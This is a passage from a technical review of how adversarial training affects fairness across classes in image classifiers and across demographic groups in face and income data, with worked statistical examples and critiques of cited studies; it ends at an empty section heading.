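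Inequality between classes depends on more than average robustness. Croce and colleagues found that MART, a variant of adversarial training, had noticeably higher relative spread than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of about 57%. Inequality also depends on the type of attack. Accuracy on deer dropped sharply under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks, possibly because the features networks use to recognise deer are especially sensitive to small changes across the whole picture.

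### Scoring classes by confidence

The GF-Score, with which Shah and colleagues found cats to be the weakest class in most CIFAR-10 networks, measures robustness without attacking the network. It is built on an overall robustness score that Li, Chen and Ho (2023) introduced in *GREAT Score*. Each picture's score depends on the network's margin of confidence, and a wrong answer scores zero:

score = √(π/2) · max(confidence in correct class − confidence in strongest rival, 0)

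The constant √(π/2) is about 1.25, which is therefore the highest possible score. Li and colleagues average the score over all pictures, while Shah and colleagues average it separately for each class. From the class scores they compute the gap between the best and worst class, the worst-class score and two other measures:

- The Gini coefficient, borrowed from the study of income inequality, is the average difference between all pairs of class scores divided by twice the mean score. It is zero when all classes are equal.
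- The penalised score is the mean minus half the gap, so it ranks networks by robustness and equality together.

The gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and was generally wider in networks with a higher average score. Shah and colleagues take this as new evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. However, the pattern in their tables differs for the Gini coefficient and the worst-class score. In the rank correlations below, which are calculated from those tables, −1 means the rankings are exactly opposite and 1 means they are identical.

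| Measure | Correlation with average score | Correlation with robust accuracy on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst class | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.81 | −0.67 |
| Worst-class score | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Networks with higher average scores have wider gaps between classes, but they are more equal by the Gini coefficient, and their worst class usually scores higher too. One exception is the network listed as Augustin2020, which has the widest gap. Its average score is the second highest (0.488), but its worst-class score is only the fifth highest (0.218), and it ranks fifth by the penalised score.

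The five ImageNet networks follow the same pattern. As the average score rises from 0.280 to 0.545, the gap widens from 1.13 to 1.23 and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The gap is not very informative here because, among 1,000 classes, some will nearly always score close to zero and others close to the maximum. In the two networks with the lowest average scores, the worst class scored 0 to three decimal places.

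### What the confidence score leaves uncertain

A network can be confident without being hard to attack. Augustin2020 and Gowal2020, another leaderboard network, have similar robust accuracies of 72.9% and 74.5%. When Li and colleagues attacked them, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each network was also similar, at 1.29 and 1.25. Yet in Shah and colleagues' table, Augustin2020 has an average score of 0.488 and Gowal2020 has 0.111.

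This difference in confidence also affects the gap between classes, which is 0.435 for Augustin2020 and 0.121 for Gowal2020. Doubling all of a network's class scores would double the gap, so the average score and the gap should be correlated. The Gini coefficient would stay the same, and by that measure Augustin2020 is more equal (0.142 versus 0.192). But the Gini coefficient does not fully correct for differences in confidence, because a change in confidence may not affect every class's score in the same proportion.

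Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust networks they tested were less confident than their accuracy justified. Among those built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for an ordinary network.

Confidence also depends on how the program converts the network's raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues tried two common formulas, each with an adjustable scale called the temperature. The sigmoid formula converts each output separately, while softmax makes the confidences for all classes add up to 1. The score's ranking of networks had a correlation of 0.71 with the leaderboard's when the sigmoid was used, but −0.50 with softmax, so under softmax the networks with better robust accuracy tended to score worse. The choice of formula doesn't change which class has the highest confidence, so each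 network was exactly as easy to attack with either one.

This casts doubt on the claim that the score is a guaranteed minimum for how much an attacker must change a picture. Multiplying an undefended network's raw outputs by a huge constant before softmax leaves its answers unchanged, so the network remains just as easy to attack. But its confidence in each answer approaches 100%. If its clean accuracy is 95%, its average score then approaches 1.19, far above that of any CIFAR-10 network in the study. A valid guarantee could not rise like this while robustness stays the same.

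The proof seems to fail at the step involving the image generator, the model that produces the test pictures. That step relies on a theorem about averaging over random noise. The noise goes into the generator, but an attacker changes the finished picture. The score may still be useful for comparing networks. Li and colleagues found that, for all 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the average score was lower than the average change their attack needed.

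Using generated pictures adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on generated pictures, and all 17 networks had higher robust accuracy than on the leaderboard's real pictures. The two rankings of the networks had a correlation of only 0.73, even though both used the same type of attack. If the generator makes clearer pictures of cars than of cats, it could also exaggerate the difference in robust accuracy between those classes.

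### Do weak classes lose or only gain less?

Comparing networks trained with the same method reduces some of these problems, though the networks' confidence can still vary. Three of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks come from the same team and differ mainly in design and size. The table lists them from smallest to largest, with Shah and colleagues' scores for some of the classes.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Gap | Gini coefficient |
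|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 75.9% | 0.121 | 0.176 | 0.447 | 0.379 | 0.326 | 0.193 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 78.8% | 0.144 | 0.201 | 0.502 | 0.468 | 0.359 | 0.191 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 80.4% | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.527 | 0.499 | 0.360 | 0.178 |

The score rose for all ten classes at each step. Between the smallest and largest networks, it rose by 0.045 for cats and 0.080 for cars, so the gap between those two classes widened. But cats started from a much lower score, so their increase was proportionally larger, at 37% compared with 18% for cars. That was the largest proportional increase of any class, even though the absolute increase for cats was smaller than for every other class except dogs.

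This differs from Ma and colleagues' FGSM results, where accuracy on cats and deer fell. A larger network may be able to improve on every class, while a larger training radius makes the task harder for a network of the same size. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study measured accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and the other measured the confidence of networks built to resist ℓ2 attacks. A direct test would be to train small and large networks at several radii and measure robust accuracy on each class with AutoAttack.

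## Why would robust training favour some classes?

Researchers have offered several reasons why adversarial training reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. A class may lose more because it is more varied, is rarer, is more similar to other classes, is less reliably linked to its background, or contains more difficult images. For CIFAR-10, the experiments best support the explanation based on similarity between classes. Unequal class sizes can't be the cause there, because all ten classes are the same size, but they can cause very large gaps in other datasets. Most of the theorems concern linear classifiers with two classes, so they leave out much of what happens in a deep network with ten.

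### Unequal spread

Xu and colleagues' mathematical example has two equally common classes. Each follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, but one is more spread out than the other. In one dimension, a linear classifier is a cut-off point that assigns values on its left to one class and values on its right to the other.

Suppose the narrow class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the lowest average error is where the two classes' density curves are equally high, at about −0.34. It misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class.

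Now suppose an attacker can move every point by up to ε = 1. The best attack pushes every point in the narrow class right by the full ε and every point in the wide class left by the same amount, so the attacked data look like two bell curves with means of −1 and +1. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising ordinary error after each mean has moved ε towards the other.

If the means are at −m and +m, the narrow class has standard deviation σ and the wide class has standard deviation Kσ, the best cut-off is:

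t(m) = −m(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) + K · √( 4m²/(K² − 1)² + 2σ² ln K/(K² − 1) )

The cut-off is t(2) = −0.34 under ordinary training and t(1) = 0.24 under robust training. It always moves towards the wide class as m shrinks. When the curves overlap more, the tall peak of the narrow class covers more of the middle, so "narrow" becomes the better guess there.

| Training | Cut-off | Narrow class, clean error | Wide class, clean error | Narrow class, error under attack | Wide class, error under attack |
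|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Robust | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 17.6 points. If both errors had grown in proportion to the average, the gap would have reached 8.6 points, so in this example robust training shifts errors from one class to the other. Xu and colleagues proved the same result in any number of dimensions for ℓ∞ attacks, and found the same pattern when they trained a small nonlinear network on simulated data.

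CIFAR-10 differs from the example in three ways. Proportional growth in errors accounts for nearly all of the wider gap in clean error between cars and cats. The theorem implies that the easy class's clean error should fall, but clean error rose for all ten classes in Xu and colleagues' experiment. In the example, robust training makes the wide class easier to attack, but it made every CIFAR-10 class more robust.

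Ma and colleagues used a similar model to study larger training radii. They allowed the classes to differ in frequency as well as spread and assumed that the test attack is at least as strong as the training attack. According to their theorem, the variance between the two classes' robust accuracies always rises with the training radius.

The example above is an exception to the theorem. Under attacks of radius 1.5, the ordinary cut-off misclassifies 43.6% of the narrow class and 33.7% of the wide one, because it lies closer to the narrow class's mean. Training at a radius of 0.25 shrinks this gap from 9.9 points to 2.8. Beyond a training radius of about 0.35, the wide class is misclassified more often, and the gap grows to 21.7 points at a radius of 1 and 41.7 at 1.5. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, although the wide class does lose accuracy each time the training radius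 increases.

In a related theorem, Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial training produces more variance between two classes than ordinary training does when both classes have the same spread. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out a gap in the proof, where one step requires a quantity to be at least 1 although it is smaller than 1 for small radii. The claim is therefore unproved, but it has not been shown to be false.

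Two experiments in deep networks give conflicting evidence on the spread explanation. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how widely each CIFAR-10 class was scattered in the last layer before the output of networks trained with TRADES. It found no apparent correlation between a class's variance and its robust accuracy. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because total variance includes scatter in directions unrelated to the decision boundary.

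The other experiment supports the idea that an attack acts like a shift of the means. If so, training one class at a larger radius than the other should push the boundary away from that class, by half the difference between the radii if the classes have equal spread. Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from cats, using a different radius for each class, then tested both classes at the same radius. The class with the larger training radius had better clean and robust accuracy.

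### Unequal frequency

Hu and colleagues gave both classes the same spread and made one of them R times as common as the other. Their classifier is linear too, but the classes can have any means, any shared pattern of correlations between input values, and attacks in any of the usual norms. The clean errors of the best classifier are:

minority error = Φ(−A + ln R / S)

majority error = Φ(−A − ln R / S)

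Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A is half the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations along the direction the classifier uses. S is the distance left between the means after the attacker has moved both classes as close together as the radius allows. Ordinary training has no attacker, so S is 2A.

Robust training lowers both A and S. A falls because the best direction for resisting attacks is usually not the best one for clean data, and this raises the error of both classes. S falls because the attacker brings the means closer together. This makes the term ln R / S larger, which raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's, because the best guess depends more on which class is common when the picture gives weak evidence. Hu and colleagues call the effect on A a change of direction and the effect on S a reduction of norm.

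They illustrate this with 52 input values, or features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The majority class is e² (about 7.4) times as common as the minority. Four features are strong, with means of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The other 48 are weak, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. The attacker can shift every feature by 0.75, which is enough to flip the sign of a weak feature's mean but not a strong one's. The robust classifier therefore ignores all 48 weak features.

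| Training | A | S | Error of each class if equally common | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| Robust | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.003% |

Without the imbalance, the change of direction raises the error of both classes from 0.003% to 2.3%. With it, the minority's error is 50% and the majority's is almost zero. Hu and colleagues proved that robust training always widens the gap when R is above 1, and that it widens the gap more as R increases, as long as the minority's error stays below 50%.

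The change of direction could also fix the main fault in the spread example, which is that the easy class gained clean accuracy. Suppose each point in that example also has 48 weak features, with means of ±0.5 and the same standard deviations as before. Ordinary training can use them all, and it misclassifies 0.2% of the narrow class and 0.5% of the wide class. Robust training at ε = 1 must ignore them, so its error rates are still 1.3% and 18.9%. Both classes now lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses far more, as on CIFAR-10.

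Hu and colleagues also showed that finding the best robust classifier amounts to fitting a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A larger radius means a heavier penalty. The smaller norm is therefore a familiar effect of regularisation, which restrains a model's parameters so that it does not fit its training data too closely.

The result depends on the assumption that the data follow a bell curve. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme values much more common. With this distribution, if the imbalance is large enough compared with the distance between the means, the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one both assign every point to the majority class. Robust training then can't widen the gap, because the minority's error is already 100%.

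Robust training narrows the gap for Cauchy distributions whose means are far enough apart. With both bell curves and Cauchy distributions, the best boundary lies on the minority's side of the midpoint between the means. As bell curves move closer together, the boundary moves further from the midpoint. With well-separated Cauchy distributions, the boundary's distance from the midpoint is roughly proportional to the distance between the classes, so it shrinks as they move closer. An attacker who brings the means closer therefore pushes the boundary towards the minority with bell curves, but away from it with well-separated Cauchy distributions.

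Hu and colleagues tested the theory on real images by training classifiers to separate two classes, after removing images of one class until the other was 2, 5 or 10 times as common. With the MNIST digits 1 and 7 at a ratio of 10 to 1, accuracy on the rarer digit was 97% after ordinary training and 88% after the strongest ℓ2 adversarial training. Accuracy on the more common digit stayed at about 100%.

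The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where a deep network learned to tell cars from edible fruit. When the classes were the same size, adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09 barely changed the gap in clean accuracy between them. It widened the gap by 31 points at a class ratio of 5 to 1 and by 45 points at 10 to 1. That radius is nearly three times the usual 8/255, but training at half the radius still widened the gap by 14 points at the highest ratio.

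On CIFAR-10, by contrast, when cats and dogs were very unequal in number, the ordinary network already got almost every picture of the rarer animal wrong, so adversarial training could lower accuracy on that animal only slightly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails. After rescaling the data so that every direction had the same variance, they found that 52% of the cat and dog pictures lay more than a typical distance from the average, compared with 13% and 16% for the two digits.

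However, this measure does not show heavy tails. In a bell curve with thousands of dimensions, about half of all points lie beyond that distance, so 52% is close to what Gaussian data would give. A simpler explanation is that the two-layer network was too weak for the task. Hu and colleagues reject this because a deeper network raised accuracy on the rarer animal only from 0% to 23%, but that is a substantial improvement.

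### Similarity between classes

The difficulty of a class also depends on which other classes are in the dataset. Lee and colleagues trained one network on five animal classes from CIFAR-10 (cats, dogs, deer, horses and birds) and another on the same cat pictures with four vehicle classes (airplanes, ships, trucks and cars). Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

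Changing the other classes moved cats from last place to first, which is strong evidence that cats are not hard to classify simply because they are varied. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that once dogs were removed from the training data, the model correctly classified most of the attacked cat pictures it had previously mistaken for dogs.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used ordinary and adversarial training on networks that separated birds from deer, from horses or from trucks, in order of increasing distance. They measured distance between the centres of the classes in a network's last layer before the output. Under both kinds of training, as distance increased, accuracy on birds rose and the gap in accuracy between the two classes shrank. Adversarial training also added less to the gap at greater distances. Deer, horses and trucks are about equally easy to tell from one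 another, which suggests that differences in their own difficulty did not cause these trends, but three pairs are a small sample.

Across all ten classes, those further on average from the others tended to have higher robust accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence because the distances come from the trained network. A network that fails to tell cats from dogs will place them close together, so short distances may partly result from poor accuracy.

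Lee and colleagues' theorems start from the same model as Xu and colleagues' and vary the distance between the means. In the one-dimensional example, with means at ±3, ordinary training leaves a clean gap of 1.6 points between the classes, and robust training leaves a gap of 7.3 points under attack. With the means at ±2, the corresponding figures are 7.3 and 24.4. The increase is thus about three times as large for the closer pair. (These figures compare clean errors before robust training with errors under attack afterwards, so they overstate the effect of the training itself.)

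In this model, distance only amplifies an existing inequality. The wide class is harder because of its spread, and if both classes had the same spread and frequency, they would have the same error at any distance. There must be at least three classes for one to be hard purely because of its neighbours.

Suppose three equally common classes, each with a standard deviation of 1, have means of −4, 0 and +4. The best boundaries are at −2 and +2. The middle class has a clean error of 4.6% and each outer class 2.3%, because points can stray out of the middle class on either side. Under an attack of radius 1, these errors rise to 31.7% and 15.9%, and the gap grows from 2.3 to 15.9 percentage points. Robust training leaves both boundaries where they were, so the middle class does worse only because the attacker can push its points across either one.

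This example explains a gap under attack but not the wider gap on clean pictures, because clean accuracy doesn't change in it. The weak features in Hu and colleagues' example suggest a possible reason for the wider clean gap. If fine details distinguish cats from dogs, while large shapes and colours distinguish both from ships, a robust network that doesn't use fine details will lose the most accuracy on cats and dogs. That would also explain why robust networks mainly confuse similar classes. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments measured which features separate which classes.

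Hu and colleagues explain that theory has mostly covered only two classes because a linear classifier with three or more divides the space into many-sided regions, and there is generally no formula for how much of a bell curve falls inside each one.

### Reliance on backgrounds

A network can also learn spurious features, which appear with a class in the training pictures but have nothing to do with what makes the label correct, such as the water behind a ship. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that robust networks rely on such features more than standard networks do. Some researchers had argued that relying on these features is what makes networks vulnerable to attack, which would imply that robust networks rely on them less.

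Their theory concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The core features determine the number, and the spurious ones are merely correlated with them. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight. For weights θ, the average worst-case loss under attack is:

(1 − 2/π) · s² + ( √(2/π) · s + ε‖θ‖ )²

Here s is the typical size of the prediction error on clean data, and ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. Robust training therefore reduces ‖θ‖ even if this makes the clean error somewhat larger. How it reduces ‖θ‖ depends on the attack, because each attack norm corresponds to a different measure of the weights. The table compares a model that puts a weight of 1 on one feature with a model that splits that weight evenly between two. It includes the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes to a picture.

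| Attack norm | Measure of the weights | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of the weights, ignoring signs | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, using extra features makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide a limited total perturbation among them. Even a feature that is only loosely correlated with the label is therefore worth using. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker can change every feature by the full radius at once, so spreading the weights across more features has no benefit in itself.

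The exception is a spurious feature with a larger scale than the core features. If its values are three times as large, a third of the weight has the same effect on the prediction, and the attacker's fixed shift then changes the prediction by only a third as much. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' example, where the robust classifier discards features that are small compared with the radius. Under ℓ∞ attacks, a feature's scale is what matters, whether or not the feature has any real connection to the class.

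Moayeri and colleagues simulated this with two core features and three spurious ones. When they broke the correlation between the core and spurious features, robust models that used all five did consistently worse than robust models that used only the core features.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks on five datasets designed to reveal reliance on backgrounds or to show objects in unfamiliar settings. The adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, especially after ℓ2 training. They also found that a spurious correlation in the training data can improve robust accuracy, as long as it still holds in the test images.

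None of this theory covers gaps between classes, so applying it to them is a further inference. If some classes have large, dependable backgrounds, such as the sky behind airplanes or the water behind ships, a robust network could use them to resist attacks on those classes. Cats appear in more varied places and would gain less. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues' experiment with white backgrounds raised robust accuracy on cats by 14 points.

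If this explanation is right, airplanes and ships should lose much of their advantage over cats when the test pictures show unfamiliar surroundings, because their accuracy would fall more than that of cats. The similarity explanation doesn't predict this change, since a cat still looks more like a dog than like a ship when its background changes. Both explanations may be partly true, as similar animals often appear against similar backgrounds.

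### Difficult pictures and overfitting

The explanations so far treat all pictures in a class alike, but some pictures are much harder to learn than others. Four of the researchers behind *DAFA* argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) that adversarial training makes the hardest pictures so much harder that a network can only memorise them.

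In a simple linear classifier trained with the usual loss, a correctly classified picture at distance d from the boundary has an influence on training of roughly 1/(1 + eᵈ). A hard picture at distance 1 has an influence of 0.27, and an easy one at distance 5 has an influence of 0.007. An attack of radius 1 reduces the distances to 0 and 4, which raises the influences to 0.50 and 0.018. The hard picture gains 0.23 and the easy one only 0.011. It can be proved that, under mild conditions, an attack always widens the gap in influence between hard and easy pictures, and that a larger radius widens it further.

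Researchers ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures by how often a network got each one wrong during training, then trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or only the 10,000 easiest.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

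The hard pictures were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, so most of them can't just be mislabelled or meaningless. But adversarial training on them taught the network almost nothing, and its robust accuracy was below the 10% expected from random guessing.

In another test, the researchers looked only at the 5,000 hardest pictures. A network trained on these pictures reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one that had not been trained on them scored 0%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose pictures that networks tend to get wrong. Easy pictures showed no such pattern, as networks classified many of them correctly without having trained on them.

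Memorising hard pictures also coincides with overfitting, in which a network improves on its training pictures while getting worse on new ones. Late in training, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training pictures just as it began to fall on the test set. Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures from the training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

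Their accompanying theorems add less than the experiments. They assume that hard pictures contain no features that survive an attack, only weak features and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable on training pictures but not on new ones. It follows that adding hard pictures to the training set lowers robust accuracy on every kind of new picture and raises clean accuracy on new hard ones. The main conclusion is largely built into the assumption, although the experiments give the assumption some support.

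The study's explanation is about individual pictures, but it would also account for a gap between classes if the hard pictures were concentrated in some of them. Cats seem likely to be one such class, since even ordinary networks misclassify them more often than any other class in CIFAR-10. A network would then memorise many of its training cats and learn less that helps it classify new ones.

Such a concentration could also make the gain from removing hard pictures misleading, because average robust accuracy could rise even as cats fell further behind other classes. The network would have fewer pictures of cats to learn from, particularly unusual ones, and the theorems imply that its clean accuracy on similar new pictures would fall.

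## Do demographic groups show the same effect?

Researchers have tested robust training on demographic groups much less than on classes, and the results are mixed. On photographs of faces, adversarial training increased the absolute differences in robustness between races but reduced them relative to average robustness, as often happens with classes. On income data, it barely changed the gap between the shares of men and women whom a model classified as high earners, but it may have made the model more likely to misclassify high-earning women as low earners. Robustness can also be a form of fairness if a model learns to ignore changes in race or sex.

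### From classes to groups

Most groups have members in every class, so when robust training moves the boundary between two classes, the people it puts on the wrong side come from all groups. If the model is equally accurate on both groups within each class, the mixture formula from the first section simplifies, in a two-class task, to:

accuracy gap between groups = accuracy gap between classes × difference in class mix

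Suppose the bell-curve example from the previous section describes loan applicants. The wide class would repay a loan and the narrow class would not. There are two groups of equal size, and 60% of group A would repay but only 40% of group B. With the same cut-offs as before, the gaps are:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, gap between classes | 7.3 points | 17.6 points |
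| Clean error, gap between groups | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Share of applicants approved, gap between groups | 16.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Share approved among those who would repay, gap between groups | 0 | 0 |

Robust training more than doubles the gap in error between groups and the gap between classes, but the gap between groups is only a fifth as large. The robustly trained model approves fewer people in both groups, so the gap in approval rates hardly changes. Equal opportunity holds throughout. Robust training can therefore worsen one measure of group fairness without changing another.

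Real groups can also differ within a class. If the creditworthy members of one group lie closer to the boundary, moving the boundary will reject more of them. A group's small size does not cause this by itself. Hu and colleagues' theorem about rare classes does not extend to rare groups, because the harm comes from predicting the common class, and a classifier that predicts repayment does not predict race. Small groups may still fare badly for other reasons, such as having too few training examples.

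### Distance to the boundary in ordinary networks

Nanda and colleagues measured whether pictures of some groups of people lie closer to the boundary than pictures of others, which they call robustness bias. Nobody can calculate the exact distance for a deep network, so they estimated it in two ways. An attack gives an upper bound, because if it finds an altered picture 0.5 away that the network classifies differently, the boundary is at most 0.5 away. They used DeepFool and C&W, two attacks that search for the smallest change that alters the classification. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, the certified radius.

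For each group, they plotted the share of members that the network classified correctly and that lay further than τ from the boundary. The area under this curve equals the group's average distance, with misclassified members counted as zero. They then compared areas:

score = (area for the group − area for everyone else) / area for everyone else

A score of −0.2 means that the group's average distance is 20% shorter than everyone else's.

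This score does not quite match their definition of robustness bias, which considers only correctly classified members. If a network is right about 60% of one group and 70% of another, and the correctly classified members of both groups are equally far from the boundary, the first group's area is still 14% smaller. Some of the measured bias could therefore come from differences in accuracy, especially as the networks made many mistakes. They chose the right age bracket for about 66% to 71% of the faces in UTKFace and 46% to 51% of those in Adience, another face dataset.

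On UTKFace, faces labelled Black were closer to the boundary than the rest in every network, and faces labelled Asian were further away. On Adience, the distance barely differed between men and women. UTKFace also showed no clear difference by gender in a simple linear model, for which the exact distance can be calculated.

Age also had a strong effect, but here the age brackets are the classes the networks predict. Faces of people aged 40 to 60 were among the least robust in every network, and those of children under 15 were among the most robust. Age may explain part of the difference between races, because Nanda and colleagues compared races with all ages mixed together. If the Asian faces included a larger share of children, they would look more robust even if race made no difference within any age bracket.

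The estimates are rough. Nanda and colleagues checked them against exact distances in the linear model, using 151 classes and demographic groups from five datasets. The attacks correctly identified whether a group was closer to the boundary or further from it than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing did so in 101. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Smoothing also changes the classifier, so it measures the distance to a slightly different boundary.

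AI4Europe's *Subgroup-Robustness* describes a similar disparity in variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. Attacks on them were more likely to cause misclassification for some groups, such as older women.

Nanda and colleagues studied only networks with ordinary training. Their results show that some groups can be easier to attack than others, but not whether robust training widens the difference.

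### Adversarial training on faces

*FARMUR* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2023) trained a small network to predict age brackets on UTKFace, once in the ordinary way and once with TRADES at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, close to 8/255. It then estimated the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary for each race, again counting misclassified faces as zero, and did the same for the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table shows each figure for both kinds of training, with spreads calculated from the published variances.

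| Dataset | Average distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, by race | 0.33 → 1.34 | 0.08 → 0.27 | 25% → 20% |
| CIFAR-10, by class | 0.18 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 30% → 29% |
| MNIST (AlexNet), by class | 1.47 → 1.96 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 15% → 13% |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes robustness less fair, because the variance between races rose more than tenfold. However, the races became slightly more equal when measured by relative spread.

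Adversarial training also made every race harder to attack. Among five or fewer numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations from their average. So the most robust race was at most 0.50 from the boundary after ordinary training, and the least robust race was at least 0.80 from it after adversarial training.

The study tested one small network and does not report clean accuracy for each race, which is what most people would notice in daily use. Its adversarial training may also have been unusually weak. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points, compared with about 10 points in Xu and colleagues' experiment at almost the same radius. Stronger training might also have had a larger effect on the races.

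Mousavi and colleagues also tried to reduce the disparity by continuing training for 20 more passes, using TRADES on the less robust races and ordinary training on the others. This reduced the variance between races by 19%, which is a fall of only about 10% in the standard deviation. It also reduced the average distance by 2%.

### Adversarial training on income data

Most other tests use tables of data about people instead of pictures. The most common dataset is Adult Income, which is drawn from US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

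Sooksatra and Rivas (2021) used it in *Adversarial Training Negatively Affects Fairness* and found that adversarial training can make a model less fair as measured by equalized odds. This standard requires groups to have the same true-positive rate (the share of actual high earners whom the model correctly classifies) and the same false-positive rate (the share of other people whom it wrongly classifies as high earners).

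Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ran a more detailed test on 45,222 records from the same dataset. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a small neural network with 64 hidden units. Neither model received a person's sex as an input. The attacker could change only six numeric fields: age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains, capital losses and a statistical weight used by the census. The strongest attack could change each field by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which for age is about four years.

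The table compares ordinary training with PGD adversarial training. The parity gap is the share of men classified as high earners minus the share of women. The opportunity gap is the same difference among actual high earners. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

| Model and test data | Parity gap, in points | Opportunity gap, in points | Balanced accuracy |
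|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, clean | 19.0 → 18.5 | 12.2 → 17.3 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| Neural network, clean | 18.6 → 18.3 | 8.0 → 8.7 | 78.3% → 77.5% |
| Logistic regression, attacked | 23.9 → 19.2 | 14.0 → 16.1 | 64.1% → 71.9% |
| Neural network, attacked | 24.2 → 18.9 | 6.4 → 9.9 | 62.8% → 74.2% |

Attacking the ordinary models widened their parity gaps by 4.9 points for logistic regression and 5.6 points for the neural network, even though the attacker was only trying to cause errors. After adversarial training, the same attack widened the gaps by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, which is 85.7% and 89.5% less. Adversarial training therefore kept attacks from widening the gaps much, but it left the original gap of nearly 19 points in place.

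The opportunity gap was larger after adversarial training in all four comparisons, which fits Sooksatra and Rivas's finding. But the evidence is weak. Rivas and Frank trained each model three times on different data splits, and the gap had a standard deviation of four to five points across those runs. Adversarial training changed the gap by that much only for logistic regression on clean data.

If the increase is real, the limits on the attacker may explain it. For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has an exact formula:

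worst-case loss = ln( 1 + exp( −margin + ε · Σ|wⱼ| ) )

The margin is the model's score in favour of the correct answer, and the sum covers only the weights w on the six fields that an attacker can change. Robust training therefore discourages the model from relying on those fields, but not on fixed ones such as marital status or relationship. The relationship field has values such as "husband" and "wife", which strongly indicate a person's sex. A robust model could depend more on such fields and wrongly classify more high-earning women as low earners. This is a conjecture, but comparing the weights of the two models would test it.

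The study covers only one dataset, two simple models, three runs and a sex field with two values. The training attack was also weaker than its nominal radius suggests. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it never moved any field by more than 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the radius in the strongest test.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair and Robust Classification*, report a sharper conflict. They compared groups by race or gender in Adult Income, hospital records and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. A model trained to satisfy demographic parity became unfair again after adversarial training. Leaving the protected attribute out of the data did not solve the problem, because other attributes were correlated with it. The result shows that developers should not impose fairness and robustness one after the other. It is weaker evidence that robustness itself causes the unfairness,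 because any further training without a fairness requirement, adversarial or not, could undo the earlier correction.

Some studies with similar titles examine whether an attacker can make a model unfair. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) attack the training data, a threat that some certified methods also address. Their attacker slightly alters photographs of one group, such as smiling men, so that the network represents them more like another group. The labels stay correct and the pictures look normal, but a network trained on them becomes biased against the whole group. In *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) study attacks on both fairness and accuracy, and how to train models to resist them. These studies are about protecting fairness from an attacker, so they do not settle whether standard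 adversarial training harms some groups.

### The equal-opportunity reversal

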